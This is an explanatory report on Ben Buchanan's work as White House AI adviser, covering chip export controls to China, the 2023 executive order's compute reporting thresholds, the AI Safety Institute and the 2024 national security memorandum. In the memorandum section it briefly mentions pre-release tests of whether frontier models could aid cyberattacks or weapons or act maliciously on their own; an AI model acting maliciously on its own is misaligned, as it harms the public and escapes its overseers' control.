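# Ben Buchanan, White House Special Advisor for Artificial Intelligence, 2023–2025

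## Buchanan's path to the White House and the powers of his post

Ben Buchanan is an American scholar of cyber operations and artificial intelligence (AI) who worked in the White House under President Joe Biden from 2021 to January 2025. For roughly the last year and a half, he was Special Advisor for AI and coordinated the administration's work on the technology. He contributed to the export controls on advanced chips for China (rules that require a licence to ship listed goods), Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and the October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI. He is now an assistant professor at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies and advises Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies.

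Buchanan came to AI from the study of hacking. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Ben Buchanan*, he earned two degrees at Georgetown University and then a doctorate at King's College London. When Meghan McGee (2018) interviewed him for *The Intersection of New Technology and International Security*, he had just started teaching at Georgetown after a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, and had already testified to Congress about Russian cyber operations. At Georgetown he also directed the CyberAI Project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, according to CSET's *Ben Buchanan*.

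AbeBooks' page *Ben Buchanan* lists three books by him. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) is about hacking and an old problem of international relations. The steps one state takes to protect itself look to another like preparations for attack, and the book applies this problem to hacking. The others are *The Hacker and the State* (2020) and *The New Fire* (2022), which is about AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said he turned towards AI in about 2015. He had come to see cyber operations as an interesting but limited cat-and-mouse game, and thought AI raised larger questions and was improving at an accelerating rate.

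### Shaping and signaling

*The Hacker and the State* argues against thinking about hacking the way strategists learned to think about nuclear weapons. Because nobody wanted to use nuclear weapons, Cold War statecraft revolved around signaling, which meant showing resolve and threatening harm to coerce an opponent without a war. In an interview with Mercy Kuo (2020) for The Diplomat, Buchanan used poker to explain how signaling differs from shaping. A poker player signals to get the other side to play its hand differently, and shapes the game by stacking the deck or stealing cards. He argued that hackers are bad at signaling and excellent at shaping.

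The book illustrates the point by comparing two acts of sabotage, according to a review on E-IR, a website on international relations. Stuxnet was malicious code, reportedly made by the United States and Israel, that attacked Iranian nuclear plants. Its creators worked in secret and made no demands. They wanted to damage the nuclear programme, whatever Iran's leaders thought or decided. Iranian hackers later attacked the Saudi oil company Aramco and wanted the Saudis to notice. They did serious economic damage, but Saudi policy towards Iran did not change. Buchanan judges Stuxnet the more effective attack.

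Secrecy is part of the reason. A threat works only if the target knows what may happen and who will do it, but a hacker who reveals a way into a network gives the owner a chance to close it. Tom Uren's *War by other means* (2020) adds two practical obstacles from the book. Victims often keep the details to themselves, and working out who did what takes time and expertise. The moment for a threat may have passed by the time that work is done.

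North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures fits Buchanan's thesis less neatly. The hackers destroyed computers and leaked films and emails to punish the studio for a comedy about the assassination of Kim Jong Un. Uren considers the operation a failure because the film owes most of its fame to the hack. But the big cinema chains did not show it, which looks like successful coercion. Uren attributes their decision to a threat of terrorist attack, so the case only slightly weakens Buchanan's thesis, though it suggests that hacking can strengthen another kind of threat.

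The E-IR reviewer complained instead about Buchanan's account of the "home field advantage" that American spies enjoy because so many of the world's cables and internet companies are American. The account does not connect this advantage to the literature on weaponized interdependence, which studies how states exploit their control of the hubs of a shared network. The reviewer thought that connection would have tied hacking to the use of trade and technology policy as weapons. Buchanan's writing on AI, published within months of the book, partly filled that gap.

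### Compute and the AI triad

In his 2020 paper for CSET, *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, Buchanan summarized modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The triad is data, algorithms and computing power. He acknowledged that computer scientists had long divided the subject this way. His contribution was to offer the division to policymakers as a way to see where governments could act.

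His worked example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator. Its engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of writing. Their algorithm had 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training tuned these until the system could predict the next word in a passage. The last ingredient, compute, is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Tuning GPT-3 took days on high-performance computers.

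Foreign Affairs published his policy conclusions in the summer of 2020 in an essay titled *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which Al Majalla has since reprinted. In it he gave the compute behind GPT-3 as 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a day, or about 3 × 10²³ calculations. He also cited OpenAI's estimate that the compute used in the top AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's law, by which the power of a leading chip doubles every two years, accounts for only an eightfold increase over those six years. Buchanan attributed the rest to developers running many chips in parallel and to chips designed for machine learning, both of which are very expensive.

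The scaling laws gave AI developers a reason to pay for more compute. These laws are empirical patterns in how models improve as compute, data and model size grow. In the simplest form, a model's prediction error L falls with training compute C as L ∝ C^(−a), where a is a small positive number. If a were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the error by about 11 per cent, and another tenfold increase would cut the remaining error by the same percentage. Progress is therefore predictable but expensive, and developers need a great many chips to stay at the front. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a 2020 paper on these laws, by Dario Amodei and the team that later founded Anthropic, was probably the strongest technical signal he had seen. It gave mathematical support to what had been a few people's intuition. GPT-3, released that May, gave him further evidence, and by late 2025 he could say that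 the laws had held for five years.

The scaling laws do not show that compute matters more than data, because error falls along the compute curve only if developers also enlarge the model and feed it enough data. Buchanan later summed up his essay as a call to stop focusing on data and start focusing on computing power, but in the essay itself he made the more careful claim that data and algorithms are critical but mean little without compute to back them up. He put compute first because it offered leverage. A government can restrict the sale of a $100 million chip-making machine far more easily than it can restrict text, and China had plenty of data and capable programmers but not the chip industry. According to the essay, China imported 84 per cent of its chips, non-Chinese companies made half of those produced inside the country, and three countries (the United States, Japan and the Netherlands)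 held more than 90 per cent of the market for chip-making machines.

Buchanan therefore proposed export controls in the essay, but warned that they might bring diminishing returns, because Chinese chip companies that no longer faced Western competition could grow stronger in the long run. He thought limits on manufacturing equipment were the most promising option, since China was less likely to succeed in building that equipment itself, and he thought the time to act was probably running out. In the terms of his book, this is shaping, because it changes China's position without asking anything of its government.

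### The dates and the powers of the post

Buchanan joined the White House in 2021 with a small group who shared his conviction about compute. His jobs there included Director for Technology and National Security at the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy.

Buchanan was Special Advisor from June 2023 to January 2025, the dates given in *Former White House Special Adviser* (Legal Tech News, 2025). Tammy Haddad, who interviewed him for the Washington AI Network (2024) while he held the job, introduced him as having been named in June 2023 and as "one year into this post", and he answered on that basis. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center gave him the title for the whole of 2021 to 2025 when it announced *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy* (2026). But the center's own profile, *Ben Buchanan*, says he was in the White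 House from 2021 to 2025 "including as" Special Advisor, and the event notice seems to have left out the "including".

His formal position is less clear. On 2 October 2023, months after he took the title, the Office of Science and Technology Policy still listed him as Assistant Director for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence (OSTP, 2023). The July 2024 list of White House Office personnel does not include him (White House, 2024), but his host at a think-tank event in December 2024 said he worked in the Office of the White House Chief of Staff (CSIS, 2024). The most likely explanation is that "Special Advisor" was a working title he held on top of a staff job in the science office, and that he worked for the chief of staff's team without being on its payroll.

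Buchanan's influence depended on whom he worked for. In the early years he worked mainly for Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who by Buchanan's account gave the group "a lot of rope" when few people in government cared about AI. Buchanan later worked with the chief of staff's office and the domestic policy side, where Bruce Reed was deputy chief of staff, and he told ChinaTalk that he had more control there. He credited Sullivan, Reed and ultimately Biden with providing political protection throughout.

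Buchanan used the post to coordinate AI policy. He kept agencies to the deadlines in the executive order, helped draft the memorandum, dealt with the AI companies over their voluntary safety commitments, and took part in talks with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. He also pushed agencies to hire technical staff. In June 2024 he told the Washington AI Network that agencies had hired hundreds of people and would have thousands "by the end of the year or next year". In late 2025 he said they had probably hired more than a thousand across 2023 and 2024. That was short of his forecast, though Biden's term ended before the end of 2025, the later of the two dates he had given.

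Buchanan could not issue rules, and his interviews in office, with the Washington AI Network and The Cipher Brief, show which powers belonged to others. Regulators of health care, finance and housing kept responsibility for AI in their own sectors. The Commerce Department could make companies hand over safety-test results under the Defense Production Act, a law written for wartime needs. It was also responsible for the chip controls and the AI Safety Institute, a new body that set standards for testing models but was not a regulator. Another White House team, under Caitlin Durkovich, handled election disinformation. Copyright was largely a matter for the courts. Nobody in the executive branch could force companies to tell the public what data they had trained on, or to watermark AI-generated images, unless Congress passed a law.

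Even inside the White House, his preferences were only one consideration. He described his view of the chip controls as "always maximalist" and accepted that Sullivan had to balance concerns that "a dork like me" did not. He recalled that when he made a point in one meeting, a colleague replied that Professor Buchanan had worked out the theory, but "what we're doing here is practice". He also said that for nearly all his time in government, staff could not use the new AI models on their official computers, even on unclassified networks.

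Buchanan had no formal powers, and he attributed his influence to his ability to explain the technology. He told ChinaTalk that he did not think he had won his promotions by knowing the most about AI, since someone from Anthropic could go far deeper into how companies train a reasoning model. His advantage, he said, was that he understood enough to explain it crisply to Biden, Sullivan and Reed, who had "to manage the entire world". This is his own assessment of his talents and deserves some discount, but the 13-word definition in the CSET paper, which he wrote before he had any officials to brief, shows the same skill. His account also fits the kind of policy involved, because the chip supply chain is so intricate that a senior official has little choice but to rely on somebody who has studied it.

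### Assigning credit

Dozens of people draft, debate and edit the documents a president signs, and the public rarely learns who wrote which line. The Berkman Klein Center's two descriptions of Buchanan differ on his share of the work. In one he was "responsible for coordinating" the administration's actions on AI, and in the other he "helped coordinate" its major efforts. The evidence for his share comes from his own accounts and those of colleagues and reporters, all of which need to be read with care.

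Buchanan's own accounts are the most detailed, and they are most believable where he credits others. He told ChinaTalk that he deserved no credit for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and named his colleagues Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan instead. On the export controls he says "we" and lists Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins alongside himself. He sometimes claims a personal role. He says that in 2023 he was "a big advocate" of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to find and fix software flaws with AI, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA then ran. This is a narrower claim than having created the programme, and easier to believe.

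Colleagues also credited Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser, for the executive order. Reed called her a "driving force" behind it, The Washington Times (2024) reported, and Buchanan described her as a key partner in it. Reed's praise was to be expected on the day the administration announced Kelly as head of the AI Safety Institute, but Buchanan's account supports it.

Reporters have tended to give other people the central role. The title of *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* refers to Reed, whom Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had charged with developing the AI strategy. Several former officials quoted in *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* singled out Chhabra's bureaucratic skill and determination as central to the chip strategy. Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic, which Buchanan advises, so two of the main witnesses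 to the chip policy have ties to the same company. On the present evidence, Buchanan was an early and persistent advocate of the chip controls and a coordinator of the two presidential documents, but not the sole author of any of them.

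## The controls on chip exports to China

In October 2022, eight months before Buchanan became Special Advisor, the Commerce Department issued the first rule cutting China off from the best American AI chips. He worked on it as one of a small group of White House staff. Three more major rules followed before Biden left office.

### How a small group won the argument

The group inherited a legal tool from the first Trump administration, the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American tools or know-how. In 2019 that administration barred sales of American technology to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, without a licence. The ban did little harm, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a history based on interviews with more than two dozen officials, because suppliers argued that goods made abroad were not American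 exports. A year later the administration turned to the rule, which allowed it to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei.

At CSET, Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan wrote reports calling for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China as a whole. Chris McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on AI, a body created by Congress, which recommended similar controls in 2021. All four joined the administration by 2021, as did Jason Matheny, the head of CSET, who held three White House posts at once, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024). Buchanan also counts Tantum "Teddy" Collins among the early advocates.

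They started with chipmaking equipment, following instructions given during the presidential transition, and then extended the plan to AI chips. Biden told them to "use a scalpel" and keep the controls narrow. Chhabra did much of the work of winning over the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands, which also make chipmaking machines, were going slowly. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was about to start full production of its new H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

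In August 2022 China held large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises made it clearer that the administration needed to move quickly, though they did not cause the controls. That month the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H100 or its predecessor, the A100.

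### Four rules in a little over two years

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department would refuse licences for China by default, and it used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign companies from selling the chips instead. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict their own equipment makers, but their rules remained looser than the American ones on which tools companies could sell and whether their nationals could service machines already in China.

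In October 2023 Commerce rewrote the chip thresholds. It also required licences to export the chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, so that a Chinese cloud company could not avoid the controls by building its data centre in another country. Officials had argued for months about where to set the limit. Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, a version of the A100 made for China, but the other three agencies and the White House refused. Buchanan was Special Advisor by then, and the result was close to the aggressive policy he favoured.

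The December 2024 rule covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

The last rule, in January 2025, covered the whole world. Officials feared that China was getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates, so this "diffusion" rule sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy almost freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out, and most of the world fell into a middle tier with limits on the number of chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the rule to make large computing clusters harder to plan in the middle tier and to encourage companies to build in the United States, which already had most of the world's AI compute. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official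 who worked on the rule, told The Wire China that selling American chips more widely makes it more likely that some reach China, but that every restriction leaves a gap in the market that Chinese companies might fill. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

### Why the A800 and the H20 stayed legal

The exact thresholds mattered because Nvidia designed new chips to fall just below them. The rule in the Federal Register (2022) covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. That score is the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800.

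The A100 performs 312 trillion such operations a second. It scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule covered it. Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second. The rule limited link speed because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The slower links made the A800 less efficient in a large cluster, but each chip could still calculate as fast as an A100.

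*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, dropped the link-speed condition. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself, which put the A800 over the limit. The rule also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit, and sold them together. The strictest tier covered chips that scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. A second tier covered data-centre chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more. To sell a second-tier chip to China without a full licence, an exporter had to notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days for a decision.

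Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 2,368, 32 points below the 2,400 line. The chip's area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. At its score, a density of 3.2 would have put it in the second tier.

| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
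|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | 312 | 312 | 148 |
| Processing score | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Link speed (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Covered by the 2022 thresholds | Yes | No | No |
| Covered by the 2023 thresholds | Yes | Yes | No |

The H20 was slow at training but very good at inference, which means running a finished model. To produce each word, a chip has to read huge amounts of data from memory, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. The thresholds did not count memory speed. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours the controls, estimated in *The H20 Problem* that the H20 was 20 per cent faster at inference than the banned H100. By then inference had also become part of making better models, because developers used it to generate training data and to let models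 reason for longer. The December 2024 rule did not solve the problem, because it covered memory sold separately but not memory already packaged with a processor.

### Buchanan's defence and his regrets

Buchanan says the controls are sound whether or not anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at almost any cognitive task. He told ChinaTalk that the administration justified them by what the chips could already do, such as modelling nuclear weapons and breaking codes, "before even considering really powerful AI systems". While in office, he had given the Washington AI Network a similar reason, citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses.

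The published rules partly support him. The 2023 text cites weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance, and does not rest its case on AGI. But it explains that the bureau lowered the thresholds to cover chips still useful for training advanced AI with military uses. A government worried only about nuclear simulations would have had little reason to restrict the A800. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are really about the pursuit of advanced AI, and Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, called the military rationale "a nice lie". Buchanan's argument justifies some controls, but justifying ones this strict requires believing that AI will become much more important, even if it falls well short of AGI.

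The first of his three main regrets is technical. He would have used the 2023 density measure in 2022. That would have covered the A800, whose density is about 6.0, but so would dropping the link-speed condition. Requiring fast links as well as processing power was the mistake that delayed the controls on that chip by a year.

His second regret is the delay in restricting high-bandwidth memory. IFP reports that the plan leaked almost six months before the rule took effect, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

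The third concerns chipmaking equipment. The administration could have applied the foreign direct product rule to all such equipment bound for China, as it had with chips, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese. Buchanan called this "probably one option" and later listed it among the things he would have liked to do faster. The third is probably the most important, because a country that can buy the machines can eventually make its own chips.

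### Leaks, weak enforcement and a change of policy

China kept buying chipmaking equipment after the controls began. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan for ChinaTalk, said that these exports had doubled, and he blamed rules that restricted one Chinese factory but not the one across the street. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists equipment, some licensed chips and computing power rented from third parties among the parts of the supply chain still open to China.

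China also obtained chips through smugglers and shell companies. Huawei used shell companies to get over two million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a processor's circuits) from TSMC, according to IFP. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) puts the Chinese black market in AI chips at $1 billion. Researchers' findings are hard to reconcile with the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Samuel Hammond, an economist at a right-leaning think tank, told The Wire China that within an hour of publishing a report on smuggling, he received a meeting request from Nvidia.

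Buchanan said the best argument against the policy was that the United States could not enforce it, though he never heard that argument in government. As he described it, Chinese companies would use subsidiaries to get round the rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security is "chronically underfunded". He does not accept the argument, but he said there were "real questions on enforcement" and that he would have liked to strengthen enforcement. In 2025 the bureau lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export policy and licences.

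The Trump administration then loosened the chip controls. David Feith, who ran technology policy on Trump's National Security Council until April 2025, has recounted that the administration blocked the H20 that month but reversed the decision in July. In August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A legal analysis on JD Supra explains that the government would take 25 per cent, and that in January 2026 the bureau replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

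This was a much larger concession than the H20. IFP calculates that the H200 exceeds the thresholds by almost ten times, a figure that applies to the lowest threshold, 1,600. The chip also scores more than three times the 4,800 that was enough by itself to put a chip in the strictest tier. Yet an official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

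In late 2025 Buchanan still said that the policy had "stuck" and that lobbying had not overcome a growing bipartisan consensus. The H20 reversal had already cast doubt on that view, and the H200 decision weakened it further. Congress had backed the controls, but Huang could lobby the president directly.

### Have the controls slowed China?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, surprised Washington in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek did much of its training on chips that Nvidia had sold legally. According to IFP, most were H20s and H800s, the H800 being a version of the H100 for China that remained on sale for nearly seven months. Phenomenal World argues that either the ban worked and Chinese companies can evidently innovate without American chips, or DeepSeek used smuggled chips and the ban failed. This leaves out the legal sales, which make the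 case better evidence of gaps in the thresholds than of what Chinese companies can do without American hardware. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

In late 2026, the best openly released Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that the US government accuses Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation probably explains only part of their progress, since companies such as DeepSeek and Tencent also had Nvidia chips to train on.

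If distillation accounts for much of that progress, the controls may have held back China's own research more than a gap of a few months suggests. But they would also protect less than their designers hoped, since a company can query an American model over the internet without importing any chips. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if Nvidia had sold freely since 2022. The controls have most likely made progress slower and more expensive for Chinese developers without giving the United States a long lead.

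### The case against the policy

Nvidia objects most to the lost sales. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent. A spokesperson told The Wire China that the controls had cost the public billions in tax revenue and enriched Huawei "without a single benefit in return". Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* adds that companies with lower revenue may have less to spend on research. IFP replies that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so a chip it did not sell to China went to another buyer. This argument is persuasive for Nvidia during the AI boom. It is weaker for the makers of chipmaking equipment, which had no comparable excess demand, but they kept much of their Chinese business.

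A more serious objection is that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. The research firm TrendForce expects domestic suppliers to take half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Defenders reply that half may not be many chips in a market with so few imports. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year. Three Chinese companies had recently ordered 1.3 million H20s. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, thought such estimates were too low.

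Beijing also wanted its own chip industry whatever Washington did. After the Trump administration allowed the H20, Chinese officials told developers not to buy it, and the internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. Critics can answer that Beijing had learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers. Buchanan had warned of this effect in 2020, which is why he prioritized controls on chipmaking equipment. But the United States restricted chips more tightly than equipment, so China had a stronger motive to build an industry and could still get many of the tools for making chips.

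Some critics distrust the policy because so few people were behind it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, and to ideas from CSET and the think tank RAND. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded both think tanks, and Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its own main funder. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that a general worry about the misuse of AI became a worry about China in these years.

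The network existed, and Buchanan's list of early advocates confirms how small it was, but it did not act alone. The Trump administration had already restricted Huawei and pressed the Dutch to hold back their most advanced machines, four departments argued over the thresholds, and members of both parties in Congress wanted stricter rules. The critics have a stronger argument when they say that people who share assumptions may overlook the same problems. The group foresaw the importance of compute years before most of Washington, but Nvidia twice designed chips that got around the thresholds written by the government it advised.

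## The 2023 executive order and the 2024 national security memorandum

When Buchanan became Special Advisor in June 2023, the White House was already negotiating with AI companies over how they should test their models. Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had called in the chief executives that May. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments, and the number of companies later rose to 15.

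The companies promised to have independent testers try to make their models misbehave or help with something dangerous before release, a practice called red-teaming. They also agreed to test for bias, publish a report on each major system and develop watermarks for AI-generated content. Buchanan, who worked with them on the text, told the Washington AI Network that anyone could read the reports and hold the companies to their word. But each company decided what went into its reports, and the government could not penalize one that tested badly. When the interviewer asked whether the companies told him everything, Buchanan said he was sure no company was telling the government everything.

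### Compulsory reporting

Biden signed EO 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, which a president can do without Congress, on subjects from housing to discrimination by health-care algorithms. To put duties on AI companies, Biden used the president's power to demand information from industry under the Defense Production Act of 1950, but not the Act's power to direct industry for national defence.

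A company training a large enough model had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, the results of its red-team tests, and how it protected the model's weights, or trained parameters, from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Biden told Commerce to draft a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

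The government could not use the order to block a model. Developers whose tests went badly had to report the results but could still release the model. Buchanan stressed that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop."

### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can estimate the number for an ordinary language model with a simple formula:

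training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, which is just over the threshold of 10²⁶.

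The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is more than 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a developer would need about 29,000 of them to reach that total in 100 days. The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was only 10²³ operations, because officials worried that even small ones might help someone design a pathogen.

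With a compute threshold, a developer can tell before training starts whether it will have to report, and universities and small companies can ignore the rule. But critics objected that the amount of compute used to train a model is a crude guide to what it can do. DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, shows the problem. According to DeepSeek's published figures, V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 3 per cent of the threshold, so an American company that had trained the same model would not have had to report it.

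Defenders of the threshold usually say it was a starting point that Commerce had the authority to revise. It is consistent with the view of compute that Buchanan had held since 2020, though it is unclear whether he chose the number. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview recorded 42 days before Biden left office, he advised the incoming administration to keep its policy closely tied to technical details. He cited the addition of high-bandwidth memory to the chip controls as an example of an update. The reporting threshold would also have needed updating as developers learned to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

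### The AI Safety Institute and the new staff

Officials could not learn much from test results unless somebody in government understood the tests. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside its National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop that expertise. The institute wrote guidance on topics such as how to organise red-teaming and how to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

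The institute was not a regulator, but according to Buchanan, Commerce would base its mandatory questions on the institute's guidance. A company that ignored the guidance might still have had to explain its testing to Commerce.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to major models before and after release. Buchanan told CSIS that their engineers wanted the help because they knew little about biological weapons, a subject that the departments of Energy and Defense had studied for decades. The institute had also hired Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the standard method for training models on human feedback. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that the agreements did not cover every leading company or require anyone to publish the results.

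Agencies ran the order's hiring drive through existing fellowship schemes and a single website for all federal AI jobs. Buchanan had expected recruitment to be difficult because AI companies pay so well, but he told the Washington AI Network that agencies were turning good applicants away. About 30 of the largest agencies also appointed a chief AI officer, as the order required.

### The memorandum and its companion framework

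EO 14110 largely left out the military and the intelligence agencies. Biden gave his staff 270 days to draft a separate memorandum for them. In June 2024 Buchanan said that the White House had met every deadline in the order so far, "but that means we can't miss on July 26th". Biden did not sign the memorandum until 24 October. That December, Buchanan told CSIS that the administration had finished all the order's tasks on time, and named the memorandum as one of them. He can be right only in the narrow sense that the order required a draft by July, not a signed document.

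Buchanan's part in the memorandum is better documented than his part in the order. He was working on the memorandum in June 2024, and gave that as his reason for missing the G7 summit where the Pope spoke about AI. He also explained its reasoning in detail. He said the Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, radar and the internet, so the government understood those technologies and could shape them. But private companies paid for modern AI, so officials had to learn about it from outside.

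Defence officials had used AI for decades, but Buchanan said these were mostly systems built for one task, such as recognising objects in images, whereas the new models could do many. In the memorandum Biden therefore told the agencies to adopt the most capable general-purpose models, change purchasing rules that kept new suppliers out and recruit people who understood the technology. He also made it an intelligence priority to protect American AI companies from foreign spies.

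Another task, helping companies get permits for data centres and the power plants to run them, went to the chief of staff's office, where Buchanan worked. He called it "the tasking that we gave to ourselves". The work led to a January 2025 order offering federal land for data centres. Trump revoked the order that July.

The AI Safety Institute became the companies' main point of contact with the government. Biden gave it 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Testers would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, or act maliciously on their own. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department would cover nuclear risks. The 180 days ended in April 2025, three months into Trump's term. Buchanan accepted that much of the work would fall to others.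 In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a March 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, he said the administration had been "building a foundation" for the next team.

A companion framework barred the agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. They also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff, or to remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Other high-impact uses were allowed, but agencies had to assess the risks and train the people who operated the systems.

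Civil-liberties groups objected that the agencies would be policing themselves. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards for high-impact uses if they would seriously impede the agency's work. Several of the prohibitions covered only "unlawful" conduct, which was already forbidden, and outsiders could not check secret uses. A few weeks before the signing, Buchanan told Scripps News, in *Biden's AI advisor speaks on AI policy*, that the document would explain how AI changed military strategy "and crucially, how it doesn't", with some decisions staying under human control. The bans on nuclear and biometric uses support his claim. But he did not answer the groups' objection, because he did not say who outside the agencies would enforce the bans.

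### Overreach and burden

A panellist at the CSIS event had said that the order and the memorandum read as if different administrations had written them. Buchanan replied that the same people wrote both, and that developers can go faster when they go more safely. He pointed to the railways, where companies and the government agreed safety standards after many accidents, and trains then ran faster. He used this example to support a "light touch" without regulation. But Congress required air brakes and automatic couplers on American railways in 1893, after voluntary agreement had failed to make them universal. The example supports his claim that safety can help an industry grow, but it also suggests that standards may need the force of law.

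Critics thought the order already had too much force. They argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to secure supplies for national defence, to oversee a new industry without a vote in Congress. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked. The order's demand for information did, however, use the part of the act that interfered least with the companies. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the administration was using its powers "to the fullest" and that "at some point we are going to need Congress". This is a fair defence of the order as a stopgap, but he was also conceding that the president could not build a lasting system alone.

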